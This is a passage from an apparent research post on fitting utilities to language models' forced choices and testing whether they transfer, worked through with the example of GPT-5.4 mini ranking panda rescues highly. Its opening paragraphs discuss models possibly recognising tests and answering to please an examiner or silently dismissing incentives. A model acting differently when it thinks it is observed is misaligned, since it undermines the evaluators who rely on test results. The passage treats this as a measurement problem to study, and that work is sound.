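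If a model recognizes that it is being tested, this could distort either the choices used to fit its utilities or the later task used to check whether they transfer. A forced choice between saving two groups of people is obviously artificial, so a model might give the answer it thinks an examiner wants. The fitted utilities would then describe its test answers, and it would be unsurprising if they failed to predict its behaviour in other tasks. Alternatively, the preferences might be real but have no effect on an essay because the model doesn't expect the money offered for pandas to be paid.

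The second problem would have to be common to explain this result. Suppose preferred outcomes would win 60% of decisive comparisons if the model took the prize seriously, and 50% if it didn't. The model would then have to dismiss the prize in at least 64% of comparisons to bring the average down to 53.6%, the top of Zhou and Ackerman's interval. They report little suspicion in the model's reasoning, which makes this less likely. But a model can doubt the prize without writing that down, and more capable models may doubt it more often.

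A model can recognise that a prompt is suspicious and still be influenced by it. In the giraffe example, Claude Opus 4.6 described the bet as an attempt to manipulate its answer and decided to ignore it, but its estimate still favoured the good cause.

To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to vary how much a prompt looks like a test while keeping the choice the same, which is hard to do. A commenter on the forum post suggested replacing the sponsor with a student who needs to pass a class to start a career in saving pandas. That is more believable, but as the commenter points out, it changes the stakes from the pandas' lives to one person's work on their behalf. Researchers might also detect suspicion by comparing the model's activations in obvious tests with those in ordinary use.

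### Judging a claim that a model values something

One example is the claim that GPT-5.4 mini values saving giant pandas. In Zhou and Ackerman's data, saving 60 pandas has a utility of 1.70 for this model, the highest of any animal outcome except saving 60 humans. A single cockroach is near the bottom, at −2.21. An observer could assess the claim in six steps.

1. **Establish what the model did.** It chose between two written outcomes, and had to choose one. It didn't save a panda, give anything up for one, or bring up pandas itself.
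2. **List the candidate set.** The researchers allowed any utility for each of 156 animal outcomes, including different numbers of the same animal. They did not include "sounding compassionate" or "agreeing with public opinion" as possible goals, so the fit couldn't have favoured either.
3. **Check the choice model.** The researchers used a Thurstonian model and presented each pair in both orders to offset position bias. A similar check on the wording would also help.
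4. **Compare the fit with a baseline.** It predicted 91.7% of the model's held-out animal choices, compared with 50% for guessing. A harder baseline would be a simple rule, such as preferring humans, then popular mammals, then everything else, and larger numbers within each group. If that rule did nearly as well, the individual utilities would add little.
5. **Look for rival fits.** "Pandas", "endangered species" and "animals people like" would all favour the panda. New pairs could separate them, for example by offering an endangered but unpopular insect. Asking the model for its reason is less reliable. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted simple rules to models' choices between options such as two drugs. The rules predicted 80.4% of held-out choices, but the feature that a model named as most important matched the one inferred from its choices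 only 61% of the time. They also included an irrelevant feature, the symmetry of the packaging, and found that it was almost never the inferred reason. An observer could add a similar control here, such as the colour of the rescue vehicle.
6. **State a prediction and test it elsewhere.** The prediction has to say which behaviour should change. For the quality of writing, the answer so far is negative, since GPT-5.4 mini didn't reliably write better for its preferred outcomes on any of the four tasks. These comparisons pooled many outcomes, so they weren't a test of pandas in particular. Advice would be a separate test. A researcher could ask the model how to divide a conservation budget and see whether pandas received more than their need or the cost of helping them would justify.

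On this evidence, GPT-5.4 mini ranks saving pandas highly when it has to choose between written outcomes. Based on other models, it is reasonable to guess that it would also favour pandas when advising a user. The competition results do not support the claim that it would work harder to save them.
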